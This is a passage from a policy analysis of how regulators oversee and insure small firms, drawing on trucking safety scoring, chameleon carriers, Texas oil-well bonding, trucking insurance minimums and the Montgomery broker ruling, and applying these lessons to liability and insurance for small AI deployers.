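Many new and small firms have good records despite the group averages. In the 1998 study, inspectors found 152 acute driver violations in 3,576 reviews of first-year carriers, so at least 96 percent of those reviews found none. At least 48 percent found no acute management violations. A short clean record is weak evidence that a four-driver firm is safe, but these figures don't support treating every new firm as a likely offender.

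Size and experience don't guarantee compliance either. Nearly two-thirds of the carriers that Corsi and Fanara classed as oldest had no effective system for controlling drivers' hours. A bad policy at a large carrier also affects many more drivers than one at a small carrier. GAO found in 1991 that the smallest carriers had an accident rate 20 percent above the average for all the carriers it studied, while carriers that relied on leased trucks or drivers had rates 16 to 21 percent above it. The way a firm organises its work may therefore affect safety about as much as its size does.

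Carriers over ten years old drove 73 percent of the miles and had 72 percent of the crashes in the Volpe Center's 1998 data, which exclude first-year firms. If the younger carriers had matched the older carriers' crash rate, there would have been about 600 fewer crashes out of 29,185, or 2 percent.

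## Can a regulator inspect and rate hundreds of thousands of firms?

The US truck regulator investigates only a few percent of carriers a year, and most carriers are too small for their records to show whether they are safe. Inspectors can still reach much of the traffic, because a small share of carriers runs most of the trucks. The hardest firms to oversee are those that close and reopen under new names.

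### What inspectors have time for

In the early 1980s the FAA had several inspectors for every scheduled airline and still fell behind. GAO reported in 1987 that the number of these airlines had grown from about 250 in 1978 to 325 in 1985. Meanwhile the FAA cut its inspector positions from 1,748 in fiscal year 1981 to 1,494 in 1983. The same inspectors also covered private planes, corporate jets and repair stations, so the airlines got only part of their time.

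New airlines gave inspectors more work, both to certify them and to keep inspecting them. Local managers, under pressure from the industry, mostly put certification first. In five district offices, inspectors spent about 80 percent of their time in fiscal 1985 on certification and other non-inspection tasks. GAO also checked whether 92 airlines had received 28 kinds of inspection that the FAA considered critical. None had received all 28 in fiscal 1984, and the FAA did only about half of these inspections overall.

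In 1984 the FAA sent special teams to 43 airlines that an initial check had singled out. They found 1,361 problems, and the FAA's own task force blamed weak routine inspection for about two-thirds of them. The agency then planned to have 1,975 inspector positions by the end of fiscal 1987, but new inspectors needed two to four years to become fully effective, so the larger workforce couldn't have been at full strength until about a decade after Congress deregulated the industry. The FAA also didn't know where to send its inspectors. New guidelines typically required each critical inspection once a year at every airline, regardless of its size or safety record, and GAO still found badly targeted inspections at new airlines in the 1990s.

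Trucking has far more firms per inspector. GAO's *Federal Motor Carrier Safety* (2014) counted 20,213 investigations in fiscal 2012, when there were about 531,000 active carriers. That is one for every 26 carriers, so at most 4 percent were investigated. Many investigations looked at a single problem, and only 6,641 were comprehensive visits, one for every 80 carriers. FMCSA also sent 24,126 warning letters, which its computers generated from data it already held. Letters let the agency contact more firms at low cost, but sending them gives it no new information about the carriers.

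Coverage has probably fallen since then. FMCSA now oversees more than 800,000 active carriers, about 50% more than in 2012, while its staff has grown only from just over 1,000 to an estimated 1,151 in fiscal 2026. The Truckload Carriers Association's *FMCSA Modernization Summary* (2026) puts the number of safety investigators at 300, or one for about every 2,700 carriers. If each completed one investigation a week for 50 weeks, they would do 15,000 a year, or one for every 53 carriers. State investigators would add to that. The association, a trade group, wants 900 investigators, but at the same pace they would reach only one carrier in 18 a year.

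Federal and state officials carried out 3.6 million roadside inspections in fiscal 2010, compared with about 15,000 in-depth reviews of carriers, according to GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012). An inspector at a weigh station checks whatever passes, so the work depends on the amount of traffic, not on how many firms own the trucks. But the inspector sees only one vehicle and one driver, so FMCSA has to infer from the results how the firm schedules its work and maintains its fleet.

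### Why small carriers are hard to rate

As GAO described it in 2014, FMCSA's scoring system covers seven categories, such as unsafe driving and vehicle maintenance. The agency adds up a carrier's violations over two years, giving more weight to serious and recent ones. It divides the total by the number of inspections or by a measure of the carrier's vehicles and mileage, then ranks the carrier against others with similar amounts of data. A carrier that ranks badly enough in one category may get a warning letter or an investigation.

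Most carriers generate very little data, which makes them hard to rate. Of the 315,000 carriers GAO studied, about two-thirds had fewer than four vehicles. No more than 21.1 percent had a score in any single category, and 4.9 percent had one in the category based on crashes. Altogether, 72 percent had no score in any category.

Even counting all recorded crashes, not just the fatal ones, reveals little about a small carrier. Suppose an ordinary truck has 0.03 crashes a year, somewhat above the average of about 0.02 in GAO's data. If crashes happen independently, the chance of a clean record is

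chance of no crash = *e*^(−crashes per truck per year × trucks × years)

| Carrier | Expected crashes in two years | Chance of no crash | Likely number of crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One truck, ordinary risk | 0.06 | 94% | 0 or 1 |
| One truck, double the risk | 0.12 | 89% | 0 or 1 |
| 1,000 trucks, ordinary risk | 60 | Almost zero | 45 to 75 |
| 1,000 trucks, double the risk | 120 | Almost zero | 99 to 141 |

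Two years of crash records are enough to distinguish a dangerous large fleet from an ordinary one, because their likely ranges of crash counts don't overlap, but a regulator can learn almost nothing from them about a carrier with a single truck. If one in ten one-truck carriers has double the usual risk, a clean two-year record lowers the chance that a particular carrier is one of them only from 10 percent to 9.5 percent. A crash raises the chance to about 18 percent, so if a regulator investigated every one-truck carrier that had a crash, more than four in five of those carriers would have ordinary risk.

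Violations are more common than crashes, which is why FMCSA relies on them, but most rules are seldom broken. GAO examined about 750 rules and found that, for each of 593 of them, fewer than 1 percent of carriers had a violation. Only two rules had enough violations to show a substantial and consistent link with crashes in all of GAO's tests. The measures of exposure are also weak, since more than half of the carriers hadn't reported their mileage.

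The scores show signs of this lack of data. Among carriers with an unsafe driving score, 96 percent of those with one vehicle ranked badly enough for FMCSA to intervene, compared with 11 percent of those with 101 to 500 vehicles. FMCSA replied that a small carrier gets a score only after several violations, and that so many are worrying in a firm that is rarely inspected. That is reasonable, but GAO noted that one more violation, however minor, could move a one-truck carrier straight from no score to priority status.

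The scores for drivers' hours are harder to defend. FMCSA ranked carriers with 3 to 10 inspections against one another, and separately ranked those with 11 to 20. Of the carriers with 9 or 10 inspections, 53 percent ranked badly enough for intervention. The share rose to 64 percent among those with 11 or 12, which were compared with carriers that had more data. Carriers with one or two more inspections are unlikely to be that much more dangerous.

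### Borrowing data from similar firms

Statisticians often deal with sparse records by pooling, which means combining a firm's own record with the average for its group. One way is to treat every carrier as if it started with a typical record, such as 3 crashes in 100 truck-years (one truck-year is one truck operating for a year):

pooled rate = (3 + the carrier's crashes) ÷ (100 + the carrier's truck-years)

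A one-truck carrier with one crash in two years has a raw rate of 0.5 crashes per truck-year, nearly 17 times the average. Its pooled rate is 4 ÷ 102, or 0.039, which is only slightly above average. The rate for a 1,000-truck fleet with 120 crashes over the same two years barely changes, from 0.060 to 0.059, because its own record outweighs the group's. The starting figure of 100 truck-years is invented. In practice, statisticians estimate it from how much carriers' underlying rates differ. The less they differ, the more weight the group average gets.

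Pooling stops a single unlucky crash from putting a small carrier at the top of the list, but it can't identify which small carriers are dangerous. Every one-truck carrier with a clean two-year record gets the same pooled rate of 0.029, including those with double the risk. The regulator can improve the estimate by using narrower groups, such as first-year carriers or carriers of hazardous materials, but then a careful new firm gets a worse score because other new firms crash. That may be acceptable when the agency is choosing whom to visit, but it is much harder to justify when the agency is deciding whether to shut a firm down.

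A small AI deployer that runs many tasks would build up a longer record than a small carrier, but the regulator would have to know how many of those tasks went wrong. Errors such as unfairly rejecting a job applicant may go unnoticed.

### Scoring fewer firms more reliably

GAO tested what would happen if FMCSA scored only carriers with at least 20 inspections or 20 vehicles, depending on the category. It calculated scores from two years of records and then counted crashes over the next 18 months.

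| | FMCSA's method | GAO's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers with at least one score | 28% | 14% |
| Share of all later crashes at scored carriers | 86% | 78% |
| Carriers labelled high-risk | 7,201 | 6,007 |
| Share of high-risk carriers that later crashed | 39% | 67% |
| Later crashes at high-risk carriers | 12,624 | 22,961 |
| Later crashes per 100 vehicles at high-risk carriers | 8.4 | 8.3 |

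Two-thirds of the carriers that GAO's alternative labelled high-risk went on to crash, a far higher share than under FMCSA's method, but much of that improvement comes from picking larger carriers. The figures imply that the average high-risk carrier had about 21 vehicles under FMCSA's method and 46 under GAO's, and a larger fleet is more likely to have at least one crash even if its trucks are no more dangerous. The two high-risk groups had almost the same crash rate per vehicle, about two and a half times the average for all carriers.

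The alternative still makes better use of scarce investigators, because each investigation would cover more than twice as many future crashes. But another 14 percent of carriers would lose their scores, and the unscored carriers' share of crashes would rise from 14 to 22 percent. FMCSA would have to find the dangerous firms among them through complaints, crash reports and special inspection campaigns.

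How reliable a score needs to be depends on its use. An unreliable score wastes some investigators' time if FMCSA uses it to plan visits, but it could destroy a safe business if FMCSA uses it to ban a carrier. At the time of GAO's study, FMCSA could declare a carrier unfit only after an on-site inspection, but it planned to let performance data count towards that decision. Insurers and freight customers were already using the scores to compare carriers, although FMCSA warned against drawing conclusions about safety from them.

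GAO had been more positive in 2007 about an earlier scoring system, saying it generally did a good job of identifying high-risk carriers. That system gave priority to carriers that ranked in the worst quarter in at least two of four areas, so it could miss one that was extremely bad in a single area. GAO later reported that FMCSA had rejected the 2014 recommendation to revise the newer method and taken no action, because the agency thought the scores were good enough for setting priorities.

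### Firms that come back under another name

A safety record is useful only if a firm can't escape it by registering again under a new identity. Trucking and bus firms that do this to shed a bad record or avoid penalties are called chameleon carriers. In August 2008 a bus crashed in Sherman, Texas, killing 17 passengers. FMCSA had ordered the operator off the road two months earlier, but the operator had kept running under a new identity. At the time, an owner could apply online using the same business name, address and phone number as the banned firm, and FMCSA had no process for detecting this. GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2009) identified 20 bus companies that had probably re-formed after being ordered off the road.

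FMCSA responded to the Sherman crash by checking every new application from bus companies that carry passengers for hire, and from 2009 it did the same for household movers. By May 2011 it had checked 5,777 applicants. It rejected 1,408 of them, and another 594 withdrew. A further 527 movers, more than one in six, changed their applications to general freight, which FMCSA didn't check. Agency officials suspected that some had done so to avoid the review.

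Freight carriers made up most of the 98 percent of new applicants that nobody checked. For its 2012 report, GAO searched the records of all new applicants from 2005 to 2010 for those whose details matched those of an earlier carrier with a motive for hiding, such as a severe crash, a fine or bankruptcy. It found 5,640, or 1.7 percent of the total. Of these, 18 percent later had a crash that injured or killed someone, compared with 6 percent of other applicants.

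The matches don't prove that all 5,640 were chameleons. A family may reorganise its firm after a death or divorce, a new owner may buy another carrier's trucks, and two firms may choose the same name by chance. GAO tested for this by comparing earlier carriers that had a motive to evade their records with those that didn't. Carriers with a motive were about twice as likely to match a new applicant, which suggests that some were evading their records, but also that roughly half of the matches would have occurred anyway.

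The difference in crashes is also weaker evidence than it seems, because GAO didn't adjust for how much applicants drove. Its comparison included firms that registered but never operated, which can't have crashed. A firm that inherits trucks and customers from an earlier business probably starts with more work than a true beginner. If 6 percent of ordinary applicants have a severe crash, about 17 percent of applicants with three times the exposure would have one, even if they drove as safely. The comparison is good evidence that these applicants deserve a closer look, but it doesn't show that they are three times as dangerous per mile. They also made up only 5 percent of the new applicants that had severe crashes, so catching every chameleon would leave the other 95 percent.

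A regulator has a strong reason to catch chameleon carriers, which are old firms disguised as new ones, before they start operating. An applicant for a for-hire permit has to satisfy the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) that it is fit, but once the firm has its permit, FMCSA has to prove that it is the old firm in disguise. The Government Accountability Office found that investigators were collecting evidence to meet both state and federal legal tests because it was unclear which applied. The fine for evading the rules was $200 to $500 for a first offence. FMCSA could also pursue a proven chameleon for its predecessor's unpaid penalties, but chameleon cases took a lot of work. In 2026 the Truckload Carriers Association counted no more than ten senior investigators for complex cases of this kind.

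Software can do much of the early screening. GAO estimated that FMCSA could check every suspicious freight applicant by adding two or three specialists to its team of six. FMCSA then built a similar tool. FMCSA's *Implementation of Methodology to Identify Chameleon Carriers* describes how the tool scores an applicant's similarity to earlier carriers and then checks for a motive. The tool has less data than GAO had, because new applicants often lack one of the business identification numbers that GAO used. In February 2016 FMCSA extended screening to all new applicants, according to GAO. Private carriers remained a weak point because, in 2012, FMCSA had no power to refuse them registration, even if it recognised the owner.

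### First-year audits and the new registration system

New carriers also have to pass a safety audit, which in 2012 was due within 18 months of starting work. Auditors mainly teach owners the rules and check whether they can follow them. A carrier that fails has 45 to 60 days to propose corrections before FMCSA revokes its registration, and it may keep operating during that time. In 2009 FMCSA added six yes-or-no questions about links with other carriers, but until August 2012 it gave auditors little guidance on telling suspicious answers from innocent ones.

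Officials probably struggled to keep up with audits of new carriers. They completed almost 33,000 in fiscal 2010, while 65,630 carriers applied or registered in 2010. A backlog would have grown unless about half of the new carriers closed or never started operating. FMCSA said that thousands of applicants left the industry soon after applying, so the difference between the two figures overstates the backlog. An owner who closes and re-registers before the audit is due might also never face one.

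Audits are still compulsory, but the Truckload Carriers Association's *FMCSA Modernization Reform* (2026) says that oversight of new carriers often begins only after they have started operating, and that registration and vetting are still split among old computer systems. Established carriers would gain from stricter entry rules because they would face fewer new competitors, but FMCSA acknowledges some of the same problems in its own plans.

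In its fiscal 2026 budget request, FMCSA proposed replacing its registration system, which was more than 30 years old, and adding better identity checks to reduce fraud. Trucking Dive reported that the agency planned to release the new system, called Motus, in 2025. The association made its complaint in June 2026, which suggests that the change was incomplete by then. FMCSA's fiscal 2027 request still describes identity theft and manipulated safety records as serious threats and lists better technology as a priority, so it is unclear how thoroughly the agency now checks who is behind a new application. The association's proposals for more investigators and specialist staff would require Congress to authorise new fees.

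FMCSA's *Fees for the Unified Carrier Registration Plan and Agreement* (2026), in force since the start of October, raises annual registration fees by an average of 20 percent from the 2027 registration year. The money helps states pay for safety programmes and enforcement. A one-truck carrier will pay about $55 a year, which is less than an average FMCSA employee costs per hour in pay and benefits, so its fee would pay for very little individual attention.

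### Following the trucks

A regulator that can't visit every firm can concentrate on the largest. In GAO's 2014 study, about 270 carriers had more than 1,000 vehicles each. They made up less than 0.1 percent of the carriers studied but had 29 percent of the vehicles FMCSA oversaw. About 22,000 carriers, or 7 percent, had more than 20 vehicles. The 20,213 investigations in 2012 would almost have been enough to visit each of them once.

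As with work sites, an inspector may do more good at a large carrier than at a small one, even if the small one has more crashes per truck. At 0.03 crashes per truck a year, a 1,000-truck fleet has about 30 crashes, and a visit that leads to a 1 percent reduction prevents 0.3 a year. A one-truck carrier with twice that rate has 0.06 crashes a year, so a visit that halves its risk prevents 0.03. Visiting the fleet is the better use of time unless it takes more than ten times as long, which it might well if the fleet has dozens of depots.

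Fleet size is also a poor guide to which firms to check when one small firm can cause a disaster. Because a single bus crash can kill many people, FMCSA was unwilling to exempt any for-hire bus company from its checks, even though GAO found that most showed no sign of being chameleons. If investigators visited only large fleets, no fine would deter the rest, because they would face no chance of an investigation. Even if a carrier that saves $5,000 a year by neglecting maintenance has a one-in-26 chance of an investigation that would catch it, the penalty has to exceed $130,000 to make neglect unprofitable.

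FMCSA can at least base these choices on a register of carriers, the fleets they report, and millions of roadside inspections. Businesses in the US generally don't have to register their use of AI, so an AI regulator may have to rely largely on complaints, as New York City has done with its law on AI in hiring.

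## Who pays when a small firm causes harm it cannot afford?

When a small firm causes more harm than it can pay for, its victims bear the rest of the loss unless an insurer or a larger company is also liable. The firm also has less reason to be careful, because it can lose no more than it owns. Requiring small oil and gas producers in Texas to hold financial cover sharply reduced the environmental damage they caused, partly by driving many of them out of business. Few laws require organisations that use AI to hold similar cover.

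### Why lawsuits barely deter a firm with few assets

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models firms that could cause more harm than their assets would cover. A firm with $30,000 treats a $100,000 accident exactly like a $30,000 one, since either would take everything it has. Such a firm is judgment-proof in Shavell's sense, even though it has money in the bank.

Suppose a precaution costing $50,000 a year lowers the yearly chance of a $10 million accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. It prevents $100,000 of expected harm a year, so its benefit to society is twice its cost. But a firm with $200,000 in assets can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves it only 1 percent of $200,000, or $2,000 a year, and the firm will skip it.

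The legal rule makes some difference. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care, so taking the precaution frees it from liability and saves it 2 percent of its assets, compared with 1 percent under strict liability. A firm in this example would take the precaution once it had $2.5 million under a negligence rule or $5 million under strict liability. With $200,000, it would skip the precaution under either rule.

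Limited assets also give firms a reason to take on work they should decline. Without the precaution, the firm causes $200,000 of expected harm a year but expects to lose only $4,000, so it would accept the work for a profit of $10,000. A safety rule can force it to take the precaution. But Shavell points out that a firm that follows the rules still doesn't pay for any harm that occurs, so too many firms may take up the activity.

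Such a firm has little reason to buy insurance. If the firm with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of its premium pays for losses its victims would otherwise bear. A law can make it buy cover anyway. If premiums reflect risk, each dollar of cover in the example costs two cents a year without the precaution and one cent with it. The saving on premiums pays for the precaution once cover reaches $5 million, or $4.8 million if the firm also counts the lower risk to its own assets. A requirement of $1 million would help pay victims but save the firm only $10,000 in premiums, far less than the precaution costs.

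Compulsory insurance encourages care only if the insurer can tell whether a firm took precautions. If it can't, careful and careless firms pay the same premium, and in Shavell's model a fully insured firm then takes no care. Compulsory insurance could then cause more accidents than no insurance, because an uninsured firm at least risks its own money.

A government could instead require firms to have enough assets to pay for a bad accident. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant with expected losses of about $100,000 but a worst case of several million dollars. A firm willing to pay the $100,000 should be allowed to operate, yet a $2 million asset requirement could exclude it. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that insurance requirements can shut out poorer firms in the same way. The law can also threaten owners with prison, or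 make a richer company with some control over the firm share its liability.

### What happened when Texas made drillers buy cover

When an oil or gas well stops producing, the operator has to plug it, or it may leak methane and contaminate groundwater. If the operator goes out of business first, the well becomes an orphan well and the state may have to plug it. Before 2002, a small Texas operator could often take the income from a well and leave the public to pay for plugging it.

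In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring all well operators to post a bond or similar guarantee. Until then, only some had needed one. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers set the price based on an operator's safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs. An operator with ten wells or fewer could comply with a bond of only $25,000.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the way Texas introduced the rule to measure its effects. Operators renew their licences every year in a month that the state assigns, and each had to comply at its first renewal from March 2002. For a year, therefore, some firms were under the rule while similar firms were not. Firms could not choose their month, and Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* found no sign that firms with different renewal months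 differed in output or number of leases. (A lease is the unit of land on which an operator produces.)

The share of firms leaving the industry rose by 5 to 7 percentage points in the year the rule took effect. The increase was mostly among the smallest firms.

| Firms by size | Approximate yearly revenue (2010 dollars) | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | Under $27,000 | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
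| Second fifth | $27,000–$86,000 | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Third fifth | $86,000–$251,000 | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | $251,000–$1.05 million | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | Over $1.05 million | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The sample had about 6,100 firms a year, so the rule caused roughly 300 to 400 extra closures. Some of these firms might have closed soon anyway, which would help explain the low rates in 2003. Boomhower found an effect of 7.5 percentage points when he compared Texas with neighbouring Louisiana, so a national slump does not explain the jump.

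Small firms that stayed produced less. Output among the smallest 80 percent of firms fell by about 5 percent when they came under the rule. In the years before and after, licence renewal had no measurable effect on output. Much of the production moved to other operators. Among the smallest three-fifths of firms, 15.6 percent of leases changed hands that year, compared with 9.0 percent in nearby years. Among their best leases, 12.8 percent changed hands, compared with 3.9 percent in nearby years.

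The environmental results were larger.

| Outcome | Smallest 80% of firms | All firms |
|---|---|---|
| Orphan wells per lease at firms that closed | −76% | −65% |
| Violations of water-protection rules | −33% | −25% |
| Blowouts per active drilling rig | Not known | −69% |

This evidence is weaker than the evidence for closures and output, because it comes mostly from comparing Texas before and after the law. The fall in blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas, shrinks to 51 percent when Boomhower uses Louisiana as a comparison. Many blowout records also don't clearly identify the operator, so he could not calculate separate figures for small firms. The result for orphan wells is firmer, because the change was concentrated among small firms and hardly appeared among large ones.

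The number of wells orphaned each month fell from about 16 to 3. Boomhower estimates the damage from an orphan well at about $119,900, which puts the benefit of the drop at nearly $19 million a year. But $109,000 of the $119,900 is the risk to groundwater, which is based on rough estimates of how often wells leak and a survey of what households would pay for clean water. If only methane and the state's plugging costs are counted, the benefit is about $1.7 million a year.

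Texas also lost some production from high-cost wells, although Boomhower thinks the harm from those wells may have exceeded their value. The loss of careful small firms is harder to measure. A bond costs more than the expected damage because the insurer must investigate the firm and cover its own expenses, and Boomhower acknowledges that the extra cost can exclude firms that would otherwise be profitable.

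In *Direct Testimony of Robert Arscott, Ph.D.* (2025), Arscott quoted that point when he opposed higher bonds in New Mexico on behalf of the state's independent producers. He said that some operators can offer only cash, and that tying it up can cost them 10 percent or more a year. At 10 percent, the proposed bond of $150,000 for each inactive or low-producing well would cost $15,000 a year. He also objected to a rule that would apply the higher amount to all of an operator's wells once more than 15 percent were inactive or low-producing. In his example, one declining well would raise a ten-well operator's bond from $400,000 to $1.5 million. Arscott was testifying for an interested party, but a regulator could address his second objection by dropping the 15 percent threshold and keeping the higher bond for risky wells.

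The Texas law did not solve the problem permanently. By April 2026 the state had a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). The bond amounts that applied in 2002 dated from 1991 (McFarland, *RRC Sunset Review Part III*), so inflation had been eroding them from the start.

Large firms can also pass the cost of plugging wells to small firms. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a study by Boomhower and two colleagues of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. Five years after a sale from a large firm to a small one, a well that had stopped producing was about 9 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than one kept by a large firm. Small firms may buy old wells because they can run them more cheaply, and the wells they bought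 were more likely to stay in production. But large firms may also sell because the buyer can go bankrupt instead of paying to plug the well.

### The $750,000 minimum for trucks

The minimum insurance for most interstate trucking firms is still the $750,000 that Congress set in 1980. US consumer prices have roughly quadrupled since then, so the minimum would be about $3 million if it had kept pace. Even the original figure was below the $1 million that a federal commission recommended in 1979, according to an amendment drafted for the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026).

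The strongest argument for raising the minimum insurance for motor carriers is that victims go unpaid. If a crash causes $4 million in medical costs and lost earnings, a carrier with the minimum $750,000 of cover and $100,000 of its own leaves $3.15 million unpaid. The low minimum also gives risky carriers a price advantage, because their premiums don't include the cost of their worst crashes. *Bill in House Would Raise Minimum Insurance for Motor Carriers* (Lockridge, 2026) describes an April 2026 proposal to raise the minimum to $5 million.

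Small truckers have opposed higher insurance minimums for years. Their main association, OOIDA, says most carriers already hold $1 million or more in coverage. It estimates that a $2 million minimum would at least double premiums for small businesses, some of which pay $10,000 a year, according to Tank Transport's *OOIDA Opposes Motor Carrier Insurance Adjustment*. OOIDA predicted that a minimum of nearly $5 million would triple premiums without making roads safer, according to Food Logistics' *Independent Truckers Warn Against Additional Liability Requirements*.

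These estimates seem high if premiums mainly reflect expected claims. The second million dollars of cover should cost less than the first, because it pays out only when a crash costs more than $1 million, and few do. Insurers might still charge a lot for it if they fear unpredictable jury awards. The timing is also bad for small carriers. *Trucking Companies Confront Mounting Diesel, Insurance, Debt Costs* (LaPara, Reich and Ma, 2026) reports that they were already facing higher costs for diesel, insurance and debt in October 2026.

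OOIDA's claim about safety is more plausible than it may sound, and the Texas results don't refute it. An insurer that pays on a driller's bond can usually demand the money back from the driller, so the driller still stands to lose money. A trucker's liability insurer normally can't recover what it pays. It also has trouble telling how carefully a trucker drives, since a one-truck carrier's crash record reveals almost nothing. A higher insurance minimum would therefore do more to compensate crash victims than to prevent crashes, unless insurers could base premiums on something like each truck's speed and braking data.

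The House voted 221 to 201 to raise the trucking insurance minimum to $2 million as part of an earlier highway bill, according to FreightWaves' *House Democrats succeed in boosting trucking insurance to $2 million*, but the increase never became law. In 2026 OOIDA thanked the House committee for leaving an increase out of its new highway bill.

### When the broker chose the carrier

A truck crash often involves a company with more money than the carrier, such as the freight broker that matched the carrier with a business that needed goods moved. About 28,000 brokers arrange roughly a third of US freight. Courts disagreed about whether crash victims could sue brokers for choosing a dangerous carrier until May 14, 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court allowed such lawsuits in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC*.

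Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck veered off course and hit his tractor-trailer, which he had stopped at the side of an Illinois road. The truck's driver worked for a carrier, Caribe Transport II, and a large broker, C.H. Robinson, had arranged the shipment. Montgomery alleged that federal inspectors had given Caribe only a "conditional" safety rating after finding problems with its drivers' qualifications and hours, its maintenance and its crash rate. He argued that C.H. Robinson knew or should have known that hiring Caribe was likely to lead to a crash.

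C.H. Robinson replied that federal law blocked the claim. A 1994 Act stops states from enforcing laws related to the prices, routes or services of trucking firms, and Congress extended it to brokers a year later. The Act makes an exception for states' authority over safety "with respect to motor vehicles". The lower courts held that the exception did not cover hiring a carrier.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that "with respect to" means "concerning", and that a duty to choose a carrier carefully concerns the trucks that will move the goods. C.H. Robinson pointed out that another part of the Act blocks state regulation of brokers for journeys within a state and has no safety exception. Barrett conceded that this was odd, but wrote that it was "better to live with the mystery than to rewrite the statute". The Court did not decide whether C.H. Robinson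 had been negligent and sent the case back to the lower courts.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, agreed but thought the case was close. Congress requires carriers, but not brokers, to hold liability insurance, which suggests that it did not expect crash victims to sue brokers. But federal rules require brokers to choose a registered carrier and set no real safety standard for the choice, so blocking lawsuits would have left that choice almost unregulated. Kavanaugh expected brokers that choose carriers reasonably to win in court, but he warned that even they could face significant legal and insurance costs, and that consumers would pay part of them.

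The ruling fits Shavell's conditions for making another company liable, at least for large brokers. C.H. Robinson has far more money than most carriers and can refuse to hire a dangerous one. But it cannot watch a carrier's drivers or check the brakes before each trip, and a chameleon carrier can mislead a careful broker by hiding its record under a new name. Many of the 28,000 brokers may also have few assets themselves.

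Most carriers generate too little data to get a federal safety score, so the ruling's effect on small carriers depends on how brokers treat those without one. If courts accept that a broker may hire a carrier with no record, the ruling will mainly hurt carriers with bad ratings like Caribe's. If brokers consider unrated carriers too great a legal risk, they will turn away many safe one-truck firms along with the dangerous ones.

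There is no clear evidence yet that brokers are avoiding small carriers because of the ruling, and most of what has been published so far is legal advice. Hanson Bridgett's *Supreme Court Unanimously Holds Negligent-Hiring Claims Against Freight Brokers Survive FAAAA Preemption* (2026), a law firm's alert, recommends reasonable vetting of carriers to limit liability. A drop in small carriers' work would be hard to interpret, because rising costs were putting them under financial pressure in the same months.

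Researchers could, however, use two comparisons to test whether the ruling makes brokers avoid small carriers. Claims against brokers over journeys within a single state are still blocked, so any new reluctance to use small carriers should appear only for interstate loads. It should also be greatest where the lawsuits are new, because a federal appeals court had already allowed them in nine western states since 2020, while courts covering parts of the Midwest and the Southeast had blocked them.

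### How AI contracts and insurance divide the cost

AI developers' standard business terms usually cap the developer's liability to a customer, often at about what the customer paid over the past year. Under such a cap, a deployer that pays $6,000 a year for a hosted model could recover only about $6,000 from the developer after a $10 million accident. Many developers promise to defend business customers against copyright claims, but customers generally remain responsible for other harm caused by their use of the model. Open-weight licences often give deployers even less. For example, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides the model "as is" and disclaims liability for most damage.

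Contracts between developers and deployers don't bind an injured outsider, who can still sue the developer if the law gives grounds. Some of these contracts require the deployer to repay the developer for such claims, but a deployer with $200,000 can repay at most $200,000. The victim or the developer bears the rest of the loss, whatever the contract's terms.

Courts have begun to consider claims against AI suppliers that resemble Montgomery's claim against the broker. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software employers use to screen candidates, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. The judge did not rule on whether Workday was liable. If such claims succeed, applicants whom a small employer's software wrongly rejects could recover money from a supplier that can pay.

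Ordinary business insurance is becoming less certain to cover a small deployer's use of AI, though many small deployers probably assume that it does. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) from general liability policies. An insurer that adopts them can leave a small firm uninsured for a tool it uses every day, and a victim might learn of the exclusion only after winning a lawsuit.

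Specialist cover is also appearing. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay for certain losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. An insurer can test an AI tool before covering it and ask for logs afterwards, so it may be better able than a truck insurer to see how careful its customers are. The policies are still hard to price because no one knows how often AI systems fail inside businesses.

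Shared models create another problem for insurers. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 small firms for $1 million each, and each firm has a one-in-1,000 chance every year of a claim for the full amount. The insurer will pay an average of $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, it will usually pay close to that. If every firm uses the same model and they all fail together, it will pay $10 billion in one year out of 1,000 and nothing in the others. Few insurers could survive a loss that large, so insurers have reason to exclude AI or keep the limits low, even if the average risk is small.

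The deployers that most need insurance are also the least likely to buy it voluntarily. As Shavell's model predicts, a firm with almost nothing to lose gains little by insuring, so it has little reason to do so unless a customer or lender insists. A hospital may demand proof of insurance from a software vendor, but a tenant applying for a flat lacks the bargaining power to demand it from the letting agent.

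### What the EU's new product law reaches

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume a defect when a technical case would be too hard to prove. Manufacturers can't use contracts to escape this liability to victims.

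Suppose a clinic uses an AI tool to summarise patients' notes, the tool leaves out an allergy, and a patient dies. The patient's family could claim compensation from the company that sold the tool, and might also claim from the developer of the underlying model if a defect in the model caused the failure. If several companies are liable, the family can recover the full amount from any of them. The clinic is a user of the product, so the family would usually have to prove it was at fault under national law.

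A deployer that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it to others can become liable as a manufacturer. This could include a firm that retrains a model and sells the result. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for that product. It is less clear when the exemption would cover model weights that a commercial developer releases for free.

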